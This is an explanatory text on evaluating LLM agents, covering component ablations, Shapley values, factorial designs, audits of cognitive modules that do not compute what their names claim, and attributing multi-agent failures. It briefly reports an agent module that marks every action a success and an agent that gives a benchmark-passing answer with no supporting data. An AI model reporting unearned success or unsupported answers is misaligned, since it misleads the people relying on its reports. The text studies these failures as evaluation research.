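Suppose the bug-fixing agent has two checkers that catch the same mistakes. It fixes 50% of bugs with neither checker and 80% with one or both. If an evaluator removes either checker alone, the agent still fixes 80%. A developer who concludes that both are useless and deletes them will lose 30 percentage points. Adding either checker to the bare agent gains 30 points, so someone who adds up the separate gains will expect 60 points from the pair, when together they add only 30.

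*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that writes input files for GEOS, a program that simulates underground processes such as carbon storage. The agent has two checks that overlap, since both compare the files with the same formal rules. One is a validator that the agent may call while it works. The other runs automatically whenever the agent tries to finish, and sends it back to work if a file is missing or invalid.

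On ten hard tasks, the bare agent scored 0.720 out of 1 for similarity to correct files. With both checks and a page of notes about GEOS, it scored 0.783. Removing the automatic check lowered the score by 0.015 to 0.768, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of the fuller version (0.022). This small drop is weak evidence that the automatic check is useless, because the agent could still call the validator.

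A language model may also find another way to do a missing component's job. Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics*, studied an agent that looks for faults in computer-generated recordings of the noise inside an electric car. They compared four versions, each of which added one thing to the version before it. These are the scores, averaged over ten runs, for naming and locating every fault in 50 recordings:

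| Version | F1 score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| No ready-made analysis programs | 0.29 |
| Analysis programs | 0.60 |
| Programs and instructions for using them | 0.69 |
| Programs, instructions and a file of detection thresholds | 1.00 |

The programs and thresholds clearly helped. The 0.09 gain from the instructions is within the noise, because a difference here would have to exceed about 0.12 under the rule that Hildenbrand and colleagues use. But the instructions still changed the agent's method. In the logs, the agent usually ran the programs that detect particular faults when it had the instructions, whereas without them it tended to run a simpler measuring program and judge the result itself.

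The order of adding the parts matters too. No version had the thresholds without the instructions, so the experiment cannot show whether the instructions would matter more once the agent had good thresholds. The results also depend on the model. With a weaker one, the complete version's score on this task fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

### Shapley values

One way to avoid depending on a single order is to average over all of them. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this to divide a team's winnings among its members. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied it to the modules of an LLM agent. If *N* is the set of all *n* parts and *v*(*S*) is the success rate with only the parts in *S* active, the value of part *i* is

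$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the gain from adding part *i* to a version that already has the parts in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those parts come before *i*.

With two checkers there are only two orders. If A comes first it gains 30 points, and if it comes second it gains nothing:

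$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(80 - 50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80 - 80) = 15$$

Checker B also gets 15, and the two values sum to the 30 points the pair contributes. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the full agent and the bare one, so they never count a gain twice.

They can still hide how the parts work together. The table compares the redundant checkers with two components whose effects add up and two that are useless without each other.

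| Pair of checkers | Neither | One | Both | Loss from removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 15 points |
| Additive | 50% | 65% | 80% | 15 points | 15 points |
| Useful only together | 50% | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 15 points |

A developer who wants to save money by removing one checker would lose nothing in the first case and 30 points in the last, but the Shapley values are the same. The interaction distinguishes them:

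$$I_{AB} = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction is −30 points for the redundant pair, zero for the additive pair and +30 for the pair whose components are useful only together. The runs needed to calculate exact Shapley values also provide the data to calculate the interactions.

The number of versions doubles with every added part, so an agent with ten parts has 1,024. Evaluators can estimate each part's value from a random sample of the orders in which parts are added, but they must rerun the agent on the tasks for each new combination. *SkillShapley* (2026) tries to estimate the values of individual steps in an agent's written procedure with a limited number of runs. It points out that most existing estimation methods were designed for problems where testing a combination takes far fewer resources.

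The values also depend on what replaces a removed part. Deleting the coder would leave the bug-fixing agent unable to edit anything, so an evaluator would need a substitute, perhaps a coder with a one-line prompt. Yang, Huang and colleagues divided an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. They ran each module on either the tested model or a small model, Llama 3 8B, and tried all 16 combinations. Their value for planning therefore measures how much better the tested model plans than Llama 3 8B. It could be close to zero even if the agent would fail without a planner.

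### Factorial designs

A full factorial design runs every combination of the parts. For the planner, searcher, coder and checker, each either in its normal form or replaced by a simple substitute, this means 16 versions of the agent. If the evaluator tests each version five times on 100 bugs, the run counts are as follows:

| Design | Versions | Runs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one part at a time | 5 | 2,500 | The effect of each part when the other three are normal |
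| Half of the combinations | 8 | 4,000 | The average effect of each part, but only mixtures of interactions |
| All combinations | 16 | 8,000 | The average effect of each part and every interaction |

To estimate the interaction between the planner and the checker, the evaluator sorts the 16 versions into four groups by whether they have both parts, only the planner, only the checker or neither. The evaluator then puts the four group averages into the same formula used for the two checkers.

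Factorial designs also make better use of each run. With the full design, an evaluator can measure the planner's effect by comparing 4,000 runs with the planner to 4,000 without it, then use the same 8,000 runs for the other three parts. Replacing one part at a time allows a comparison of only 500 runs with 500. But if every run is equally noisy, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect, so measuring an interaction with the same precision takes four times as many runs.

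Ho and colleagues used the half design to test four parts: the two checks, the notes and a tool for searching the documentation. They ran the eight versions with an even number of these parts, which are the bare agent, the six pairs and the complete set. In this design, an interaction between two parts cannot distort the average effect of a single part, but an interaction among three parts can.

On 17 relatively easy tasks, the search tool lowered the score by 0.037 on average, and the other three parts changed it by no more than 0.011. The eight scores also imply an interaction of about −0.02 between the search tool and the automatic check, but they give the same figure for the interaction between the validator and the notes. Ho and colleagues tested only half of the possible combinations, and they would have had to run more versions to separate the two interactions.

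The search tool was not tested on the ten hard GEOS tasks, so its harmful effect may not hold elsewhere. With LAMMPS, a program that simulates molecules, the notes and the search tool produced most of the agent's gain. There the agent usually produced complete files but had trouble choosing the right values, so information was more useful to it than a check that nothing was missing.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five parts. Four were sets of instructions, for planning, keeping track of facts, structured reasoning and reflection after each step. The fifth described tools for searching and for submitting an answer. The main test used Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. Liu then repeated some of the combinations with ten random seeds:

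| Parts | Score, one seed | Score, ten-seed average |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tools and structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tools, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| The same three parts and planning | 0.254 | 0.170 |
| All five parts | 0.210 | 0.177 |

The agent with only the tools beat the agent with all five parts in eight of the ten seeds, which is fairly good evidence that the extra instructions hurt this small model. The estimates for individual parts and their interactions are less reliable. Adding planning to the three-part version lowered its score by 0.017 with one seed, but by an average of 0.050 over ten. When the agent also has tools, the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection is 0.126 with one seed and averages 0.045 over ten.

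Liu calculated Shapley values of +0.177 for the tools and −0.029 for planning. The formula was exact, but each of the 32 scores came from a single seed. Part of the tools' value comes from the command for submitting an answer. Versions without the tools lacked that command, so an agent could find the answer and still score zero.

The presence of the tools alone explains about 86% of the variation among the 32 scores. A model with no interactions explained 92%, and Liu concluded that developers can assess components independently. That conclusion is too strong, because for a developer who has already decided to include the tools, most of the remaining variation comes from interactions and noise.

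The effects also changed with the model and the task. Adding reflection to the tools lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.072 but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's by the same amount, with one seed each. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller model's accuracy was 0.22 with tools, 0.33 with tools and reflection, and 0.43 when it also had structured reasoning. Accuracy rose at each step, so a developer who started with tools and added one part at a time could have reached the best version, although Liu warns that such a developer would have stopped immediately on this benchmark.

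### Comparing a scaffold with more attempts

Components that make extra model calls use more of the budget, so a fair test compares an agent that has them with a simpler agent that uses a similar budget for more attempts. Smith (2026) did this in *The Little Scientist* for a scaffold that guides a model through the scientific method. The model states a hypothesis, predicts the result, writes code, tests it and compares the outcome with the prediction. When progress stops, a second agent suggests a new way to look at the problem.

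The scaffold wrote a program for finding short recurring patterns in DNA that scored 0.842 on a standard measure, compared with 0.803 for a widely used program, and ran 11 times faster. Smith then registered a plan to test ten versions of the loop against one-shot attempts by the same model. Seven of the ten did no better than the one-shot attempts. The full scaffold did worse than the one-shot attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required format and its previous attempt.

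If Smith had only removed steps from the full scaffold, the results might have shown that each step was unnecessary, but not that the whole scaffold was worse than simple repetition. The experiment is good evidence against this scaffold, but weaker evidence for Smith's broader conclusion that LLM agents do not reason beyond what they learned in training, because a model may reason within a single attempt.

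### How little a small ablation can support

In *Heterogeneous Debate Engine*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) built a tutoring system in which agents play philosophers who debate an ethical dilemma. One component retrieves the beliefs and writings of each agent's philosopher, and another lists weaknesses in the opponents' positions. They tested four versions of the system on two challenging questions each, for eight debates in total.

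| Version | Doctrinal accuracy | References to opponents' theories |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Philosopher's beliefs | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Opponents' weaknesses | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The results in the table do not support Masłowski and Chudziak's description of the components as synergistic, meaning that they achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is negative for both accuracy (−0.18) and references to opponents (−0.15), although the accuracy figure may be negative only because the score cannot exceed 1.

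Each version debated each question only once, so there is also no way to measure how much the scores vary by chance. The complete system scored 0.60 for references on one question, so it must have scored 0.30 on the other. That difference is six times the 0.05 gap between the complete system and the version with only the opponents' weaknesses. The component that retrieves beliefs has the largest effect on accuracy, but only four pairs of debates compare versions with and without it. Even if accuracy was higher with it in all four, a component with no effect would produce that result one time in 16.

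The accuracy measure is also a problem, because it counts a turn as accurate if it contains at least two keywords from the philosopher's theory, such as "duty" for Kant. Retrieving Kant's writings adds those words to the model's context, so retrieval could raise the score without improving the argument. Researchers could use the eight debates to choose what to test next, but not to establish what either component contributes.

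Some studies do not vary the components. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of eight agents that questions users about a task and turns their answers into a detailed prompt. When four people tried it, the prompts they made with the system contained 91% of the recommended elements, compared with 42% for the prompts they wrote themselves, and their ratings of mental workload fell from 39.6 to 21.7. Sankar and colleagues call these results exploratory.

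The only comparison was between the complete system and unaided prompting, so the improvement can't be traced to any one of the eight agents. A single agent that asked the same questions might have done as well, and testing one would be the cheapest next step. Testing every combination of the eight agents (a full factorial design) would require 256 versions. Testing 16 well-chosen versions could be enough to estimate each agent's average effect separately from interactions between pairs, provided that interactions among three or more agents are small.

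## Checking that named components do what their names say

Adding or removing a component tests the code that runs, which may not do what the component's name suggests. Suppose the bug-fixing agent's checker approves every patch without reading it. If an evaluator removes the checker and the score stays the same, the agent doesn't need that code, but it might still benefit from a checker that reads the patches. Cognitive modellers had a related problem, because their programs contained choices that their theories did not specify.

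### What a program adds to a theory

To turn a theory into a running program, modellers must fill in details that the theory leaves open. They have little or no psychological evidence for many of these details, and a model may succeed because of one of them rather than because of the theory. Cooper and Shallice (1995) discussed this problem as "irrelevant specification" in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*. They concluded that Newell's case for unified theories had not dealt with it, and that Soar was an impressive body of research but poorly specified as a psychological theory.

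In *Modelling the Selection of Routine Action*, Cooper and Shallice (1997) turned a theory of everyday actions into a program that makes a cup of coffee. In the theory, possible actions compete until one becomes active enough to be selected. But the theory did not specify how the selected action gets its object, so the program might have selected "pick up" without selecting anything to pick up. Cooper and Shallice added eight numerical settings and a second network in which objects compete. With altered settings, the program made errors like those of some neurological patients. Feedback between actions and objects can produce some of these errors, so the program's success in reproducing them depends partly on the added network.

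Even experts may not be able to predict a program's behavior from the theory behind it. Cooper and Shallice objected that Soar, used in the style Newell recommended for quick responses, could do only one thing at a time, so a second task would slow the main one by up to 120 milliseconds. Lallement and John (1998), in *Cognitive Architecture and Modeling Idiom*, tested this on a task in which people keep a moving cursor inside a target with one hand and, when an arrow appears, press one of two keys with the other. Their Soar model used Newell's style, and its average error was under 10% on both tasks, as were the errors of two existing models that could start several actions at once. Cooper and Shallice had overlooked Soar's ability to choose an action before carrying it out and to drop it if the situation changes. An early version of the model that did not use this ability had twice the tracking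 error.

The good fit was only weak evidence for any of the three accounts of how people make decisions, because all three models used EPIC's simulated eyes and hands, and central decision-making accounted for only 20% to 30% of the time they took to respond to the arrow. Small details also mattered. One rule in the EPIC model let it skip a 50-millisecond step when the same arrow appeared twice in a row, which happened half the time and cut the average response time by 25 milliseconds, or about 3%. Lallement and John agreed with Cooper and Shallice that there was a gap between theory and program, and added that other researchers need the code to understand a model.

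Modellers have tried to measure how much this gap matters. In 1996 Cooper, Fox, Farringdon and Shallice proposed a ratio that compares how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its theoretical assumptions with how strongly it depends on implementation details. Cooper's *Towards an Object-Oriented Language for Cognitive Modeling* describes a programming language meant to separate the two. A modeller can change one property of a memory buffer, such as its capacity, and rerun the model to see what difference it makes.

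Roberts and Beal (2009), in *Enhancing Methodological Rigor for Computational Cognitive Science*, doubted that a single ratio could summarise such complicated dependence. They proposed that modellers list the assumptions they consider part of the theory, then build several programs that share only those assumptions. Their example was a model of people guessing the rule behind a set of numbers such as 4, 8, 24 and 12. If the theory is only that people trade off a rule's simplicity against its fit to the numbers, a program that retrieves stored examples and one that calculates probabilities should give much the same answers, provided both make that trade-off. If only one matches people, its success probably depends on something other than the trade-off. *Implementations are not specifications* (2014) likewise recommends that modellers specify, replicate and experiment on their models, and warns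 them not to mistake a program for a statement of the theory.

### An audit of 25 named modules

An LLM agent can have the opposite problem, in which the program contains less than its description. In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, published an audit of an open-source agent system that advertises 25 modules named after cognitive mechanisms, including theory of mind, causal reasoning and a dopamine system. For each module, AI agents read the code, answered four questions and recorded the line numbers that supported their answers:

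1. What does the module compute?
2. Is that a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple shortcut with a grander name, an unfinished placeholder, or something that does not match the name's definition?
3. Does the result reach an output, by changing what the program does next or what it returns?
4. What else does the module change?

The auditors applied these questions to the holographic memory module and classified it as a placeholder. In cognitive science, a holographic memory stores items as long lists of numbers and combines them so that it can recover one item from another. This module instead converts its input into a code, uses the code to reset the program's random number generator, and draws random numbers. Its result never reaches an output, but resetting the generator affects every other module that uses random numbers. One of those modules picks the sign of a quantity at random,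 so the sign can depend on what the memory module last stored.

In 18 of the 25 modules, the computed value never reached an output. Another four contributed only decorative text or data that nothing used. Of the remaining three, one discarded the results of a real computation, and one reported every action as a success unless connected to an outside environment. The last computed seven intermediate results and then called the language model without using any of them. None of the modules influenced the program's control flow.

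Ordinary software tests can miss such faults because the code may run without errors. Chen and colleagues describe three kinds. A module may be connected to others but never call them, as with a "thalamic filter" that was linked to four modules and used none. A function may run but do nothing, like one that was supposed to broadcast messages between two simulated brain hemispheres. Or a module may produce a result without reading the content that should determine it.

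The global workspace module had this last fault. In global workspace theory, pieces of information compete for a place in a limited workspace, and the winner becomes available to the rest of the mind. An implementation must therefore respond to content, hold a competition and broadcast the winner. The module instead assigned importance scores from a fixed list (0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5), whatever the other modules contained. Chen and colleagues gave it 200 different sets of contents, and it returned a "consciousness score" of 0.3867 every time.

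This was one of 11 modules in the system that they tested by experiment as well as by reading the code. They recorded their predictions before collecting the data, and no experiment contradicted the earlier verdict on whether a module worked. Including a test of a second system, 53 of their 61 predictions were correct and five were wrong. The high success rate is unsurprising because they had already read the code, where most of the faults were visible. But the experiments also measured the size of the faults, and the wrong predictions were informative because they were mostly about what would happen after a repair.

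### Five kinds of failure

Chen and colleagues sorted the faults into five classes according to where the mechanism breaks down:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example | Prospect of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline defect | A faulty connection stops a real algorithm from doing its job | A planner confuses the cost of a plan with its number of steps and stops too early | Good |
| Algorithm defect | The algorithm runs, but its mathematics is wrong | The dopamine system multiplies its estimates by about 1.4 per update, so they grow without limit | Moderate |
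| Definitional absence | The code lacks the operation that defines the mechanism | The causal reasoning module guesses the direction of cause from the sign of a correlation, and is right half the time, as chance would be | Needs a new implementation |
| Silent side effect | The module disrupts something unrelated | The holographic memory resets the random number generator | Easy to contain |
| Unreachable or disconnected code | The computation never runs on real inputs | The global workspace ignores the contents of other modules | Mixed |

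These distinctions help a developer tell whether a working algorithm needs to be reconnected or the algorithm was never written. However, the classes overlap, although Chen and colleagues call them mutually exclusive. Giving the holographic memory its own random number generator would stop it from disrupting other modules, but it still wouldn't work as a memory. When tested, it found the right synonym 5% of the time, no better than guessing. Similarly, connecting the global workspace to real inputs would not create the missing competition between them.

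Chen and colleagues repaired two modules as positive controls, to check that the audit could identify a mechanism worth saving. Before the repairs, the planner failed even the example in its own documentation and solved only one of 36 tasks. They predicted that it would solve all 36 after they fixed four faults, but it solved 23. They then found and fixed a fifth fault, in how the planner recognised duplicate states, and it solved all 36.

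The other repair was to a controller that calculated an adjustment to its output and then discarded it. When Chen and colleagues multiplied the output by the adjustment, the controller's error fell by 52%, from 2.61 to 1.26, close to the 1.24 that they considered ideal for the task. Adding the adjustment instead slightly increased the error.

Both repairs are good evidence that the modules contained useful code that had been badly connected. They are weaker evidence that the mechanisms are valuable in general, because Chen and colleagues wrote the planner's tasks themselves, chose a task that suited the controller, and reported only one training run for the controller. The repaired planner worked, but its search still did not use the action term, so it did not plan by the principle of "least action" that its name describes.

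### A second system and the limits of the audit

To see whether the classes applied elsewhere, Chen and colleagues tested one module of another system, Aura. The module calculates *φ*, a quantity from integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how much more a system is than a collection of independent parts. Aura's documentation included tests that could disprove its claims. For example, shuffling the recorded history should bring *φ* close to zero, because it destroys any connection between the parts.

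The running system failed because it gave random noise a *φ* of 0.42 to 0.46 and labelled it as integrated. Aura also contained a correct statistical check, which gave noise a score of 0.000 and strongly connected data 0.84 to 0.91 when Chen and colleagues ran it separately. The system never applied this check to the result, because a table listed only two of the four subsystems it might need to examine, and the selected one was missing. Adding the missing entry and allowing enough computing time for the check should fix the fault. Chen and colleagues ran Aura on a different kind of processor from the one it was designed for. Aura might select another subsystem on its usual hardware, but the table would still be incomplete.

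The audit covered only two systems, and only one module in one of them, so it cannot show how common such faults are among LLM agents. AI agents read the code, and nobody measured whether a second set of auditors would reach the same verdicts, so their readings need independent confirmation. Experiments supported the verdicts on 11 modules, but the verdicts on the other 14 are based only on reading the code. No module in either system passed the audit as shipped, so it is unclear how reliably the method would identify a working module.

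Chen and colleagues also counted prompt text as one of the ways a few modules reached the output without affecting control flow. But as with the coder's plan, reading the code cannot show whether the model responds to that text, and the audit did not evaluate the model.

### A census of 59 repositories

To audit a module, you first have to find its code. In *The Testability Gap* (November 2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues checked whether they could do this for 59 of the most popular Python projects on GitHub that describe themselves as cognitive architectures. They used a program to extract the names of Python files from each project's main documentation and look for those files in its repository.

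In 13 projects (22%), the documentation did not mention any code files. In another 21, every file the documentation mentioned existed. In the other 25 (42%), the documentation mentioned at least one missing file. The median project in this last group was missing 8% of the files its documentation mentioned, and the worst was missing almost 80%. Documentation was no more accurate in popular projects than in obscure ones.

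Chen and colleagues searched the projects' version histories for all 186 missing files to check whether developers had deleted or renamed them without updating the documentation. They found that 159 of the files (85.5%) had never existed in any visible version. One project accounted for 66 of these, but the figure would still be 78% without it.

Chen and colleagues interpret most of the missing files as modules that developers announced but never wrote. This may often be true, but the census counted every Python file, including scripts that users were told to run, so a missing file does not necessarily mean that a cognitive mechanism is missing. The code might also be in a file with another name. Some projects also published very little history, in one case a single version, which would hide any files that existed earlier.

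They had registered four hypotheses before downloading the projects:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Missing files are nearly universal, affecting at least half of projects and giving a median above zero | Failed: 42% of projects, with a median of zero |
| Projects that use more cognitive vocabulary have more missing files | Failed: the correlation was −0.10 |
| Some projects include files for auditing themselves | 34% had files with suitable names, but there was no threshold for success |
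| Classic architectures have fewer missing files | Unsupported: all five had none, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.059) |

All three hypotheses that had a threshold therefore failed or lacked support. The first result depends on how one counts the 13 projects that mentioned no files. Chen and colleagues counted them as having no missing files. If they had excluded these projects, the share with missing files would have been 25 of 46, or 54%, and the hypothesis would have passed. Neither choice is clearly right, since a project that mentions no files makes no false references but also gives a reader nothing to check.

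Only one of the 59 projects, Aura, shipped executable tests that could refute its own claims. Failing them made Aura look worse than a project with no tests, but also gave its developers a specific fault to correct. The census did not involve running the other projects' code, so it could not show whether their mechanisms worked. For example, a project could pass with a file called `global_workspace.py` that returned the same number every time.

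### Testing whether an agent uses a component

An evaluator can find out whether a component does its job by testing separately whether the component's output depends on its input and whether the agent's behavior depends on that output. The bug-fixing agent's checker needs both tests, because its verdict might not depend on the patch, or might be sensible but have no effect on what the agent does.

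To test whether the checker's verdict depends on its input, the evaluator could give it 50 correct patches and 50 with deliberate mistakes. If it rejects 80% of the faulty patches and 10% of the correct ones, its verdict clearly depends on the patch. A checker with the global workspace module's fault would reject both kinds equally often.

To test whether the checker's output affects the agent, the evaluator could replace its verdict with a random "accept" or "reject". If the coder then revised 90% of patches after a rejection and 10% after an acceptance, the verdict would have a large effect on what the agent does next. If the coder revised 10% in both cases, the verdict would have no effect on whether it revises.

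The results of the two tests can be combined. Let *s* be the difference between the checker's rejection rates for faulty and correct patches, and *u* the difference between the coder's revision rates after a rejection and an acceptance. If the patch affects the decision to revise only through the verdict, the checker makes the agent more likely to revise a faulty patch than a correct one by

$$s \times u = (0.8 - 0.1) \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.56$$

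or 56 percentage points. If either difference is zero, the checker cannot direct revisions towards faulty patches, however well the other part works.

These tests can also explain why an ablation leaves the score unchanged. The agent may have ignored the checker, or a second checker may have caught the same mistakes. Randomising the verdict would not affect revisions in the first case but might affect them greatly in the second. The developer could then decide whether to reconnect the checker or remove a redundant one. As with Lane and Gobet's process tests, the developer can automate both tests and rerun them whenever the scaffold changes.

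An agent may use a working checker and still not fix more bugs. The coder might respond to a correct rejection by making the patch worse, or run out of budget before finishing the revision. To measure the benefit, the evaluator has to compare the final patches with and without the checker.

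## Finding which component caused a particular failure

Comparing final patches with and without the checker shows how much the checker helps on average, but not what went wrong in a particular run. A developer with one bad patch needs failure attribution, which means reading the failed run's trajectory to identify the component responsible, usually a subagent, and the step at which it made the decisive error.

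A failure taxonomy does the simpler job of sorting failures by kind, without locating them. MAST, a widely used taxonomy for multi-agent systems, has 14 kinds, such as repeating a step or failing to verify a result. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), it summarises more than 1,600 trajectories. Developers can use it to see which problems are common. But *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that MAST's creators found verification failures often in successful runs too. A skipped check in a failed run is therefore weak evidence that skipping it caused the failure.

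### Two definitions of the decisive step

Who&When, a benchmark from May 2025, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. Let *Y* be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *τ̃*⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step *i*. The decisive step is then

$$i^* = \min\{\,i : Y(\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}) = 1\,\}$$

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, introduced a benchmark called TraceElephant with a different definition, the earliest step after which failure was unavoidable. If *τ*₍≤ₜ₎ is the run up to step *t*, this is

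$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Y(\tau') = 0 \text{ for every possible continuation } \tau' \text{ of } \tau_{\le t}\,\}$$

The two can disagree about the patch that made the calendar accept 29 February in every year. Suppose the run went as follows:

1. The planner tells the coder to allow 29 February, but does not mention ordinary years.
2. The searcher finds the function that validates dates.
3. The coder follows the plan, so the function now accepts 29 February in every year.
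4. The checker runs only the test from the bug report, which uses a leap year. It accepts the patch and the run ends.

A better plan would have led to a correct patch, so under Who&When's definition the planner caused the failure at step 1. But the run could still have succeeded after step 3, because the checker could have tested an ordinary year and sent the patch back. Failure became unavoidable only at step 4, so under TraceElephant's definition the checker caused it.

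Both answers are useful to a developer, because a better planner would prevent this mistake and a better checker might also catch mistakes that start elsewhere. But the same diagnosis could be scored as right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, so scores from the two are not directly comparable.

Both definitions also treat outcomes as certain, although a language model samples its output at random. A corrected plan might lead to success nine times out of ten. An agent in serious trouble may still have a small chance of recovering, so failure might, strictly speaking, become unavoidable only when the run ends. Chen and colleagues deal with this by considering what each component was supposed to do as well as what could have happened. If one subagent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it, they attribute the failure to the verifier.

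### Naming the step from the log

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on tasks such as answering questions that require web searches and multi-step reasoning. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that 58 of the runs come from Magentic-One, which has a hand-designed team of subagents. The other 126 come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team automatically for each task. Over several rounds of annotation, experts agreed on the responsible subagent and the decisive step in each run.

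The benchmark's creators tested three ways of asking a language model for the answer. One gives the model the whole log at once. Another reveals one step at a time and asks whether that step contains the decisive error. The third is a binary search, in which the model repeatedly chooses the half of the log that contains the error until one step is left. Liao and colleagues give these accuracies for the three methods and for random guessing:

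| Method | Hand-designed team: subagent | Hand-designed team: step | Automatic teams: subagent | Automatic teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

Reading the whole log was much better than guessing at identifying the subagent that caused the failure, but none of the three methods was good at identifying the step that caused it. For the automatic teams, all three were slightly worse at this than random guessing.

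The logs were part of the problem because they record what each subagent wrote but not the prompt and history it received. If the coder edits the wrong file, for example, a reader cannot tell whether it ignored the searcher's message or never received it. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause from such a log in at least 21% of Who&When's runs.

TraceElephant includes these inputs for 220 failed runs from three systems. When a model could look up the input and output of any step, it named the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to 54% for the component and 17% for the step. In all these tests, the model also had the correct answer or the test results, which developers often lack. Without that information, its accuracy with the full records was 59.1% and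 26.1%. In Magentic-One, the model identified 52% of the late decisive steps but only 8% of the early ones, perhaps because the effects of a bad plan may not appear until much later.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small neural network to find the subagent and step responsible for a failure. On test runs from TracerTraj, a collection similar to its training data, the network identified the right subagent in 81.0% of runs and the right step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, it did so in only 45.7% and 20.1%. According to *AgenTracer*, TracerTraj's labels come from replaying runs and deliberately injecting faults. A network trained on such labels may learn to recognise injected faults better than natural ones, which could explain the drop. ASCon was more useful as an aid to a large model. Adding its predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's input nearly doubled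 that model's step accuracy.

Liao and colleagues' own method, EMFA, uses a language model to trace how information, including errors, passed from step to step. It also looks for loops in which the subagents keep repeating themselves without progress. It selects up to four candidate steps, then asks the model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. These are the results for all 184 Who&When runs, with Liao and colleagues' figures for the two kinds of team combined:

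| Method | Right subagent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 56.0% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole log at once | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's predictions | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |

Step accuracy has therefore more than tripled since the original method, though the best methods still miss the labelled step more often than they find it. Small differences between the leading methods mean little. For the hand-designed team, for example, EMFA leads the previous best method by only two runs out of 58.

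All these scores measure agreement with expert labels, and experts may be wrong about what would have happened after a correction. EMFA doesn't test this either, because it uses a model to judge the effect of a correction without rerunning the agent. A method can also score well on some benchmarks by always naming the last step as the decisive one. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an analysis of existing benchmarks in which this shortcut was correct 67% to 96% of the time. The shortcut did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replay.

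### Testing an attribution by rerunning the agent

To test whether the plan caused the failure, an evaluator can restore the run to the moment before the planner acted, substitute a better plan and let the agent continue. *DoVer* (2025) tests suspected causes this way, making the smallest edit that should help and rerunning the trajectory.

The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without the edit, however. Canale and Soulis therefore compare each edit with a placebo, in which they replay the original action through the same procedure and let the agent continue. If the agent continues *k* times from each version, and succeeds *S*₁ times after the edit and *S*₀ times after the placebo, the estimated effect is the difference between the two success rates:

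$$\text{effect} = \frac{S_1}{k} - \frac{S_0}{k}$$

Suppose the bug-fixing agent succeeds on 90% of continuations with a corrected plan. With the original plan, it still succeeds on 50%, because the coder or the checker often makes up for the omission. Correcting the plan therefore raises the success rate by 40 percentage points.

One successful rerun with the corrected plan would be weak evidence of this effect, since the agent would succeed half the time even if the correction did nothing. If an evaluator made an edit that had no effect at each of three steps, and the agent had a 50% chance of success after each, the chance of at least one successful rerun would be 87.5%. The evaluator might then blame the step edited before that success. Even with five reruns of each version, the 95% interval for the 40-point effect would run from about −11 to 91 points. With 50 of each, it would narrow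 to about 24 to 56.

Failed runs in real systems often recover by chance. In one test with the MathChat system, *MASIF* (2026) found that replaying failed runs without correction rescued 42.1% of them, and correcting the suspected error gave no clear additional benefit. In four of the study's seven configurations, however, corrections rescued substantially more runs than replay alone, so there is better support for attributing those failures to the suspected errors.

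In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures of three multi-agent frameworks on web tasks. They set the model's temperature to zero, which should make its output as predictable as possible, but only 68% of complete reruns reproduced the original failure. When they replayed the recorded steps up to the failure and let the system continue from there, 81% of reruns reproduced it. They also reran successful runs, and 85 of those 162 reruns failed.

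A rerun can also succeed without removing the cause of the failure. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, an agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the web pages it extracted did not contain the data. On a complete rerun, the agent answered 30%, which counted as correct on the benchmark. It still had no data, and wrote that it was relying on general historical patterns.

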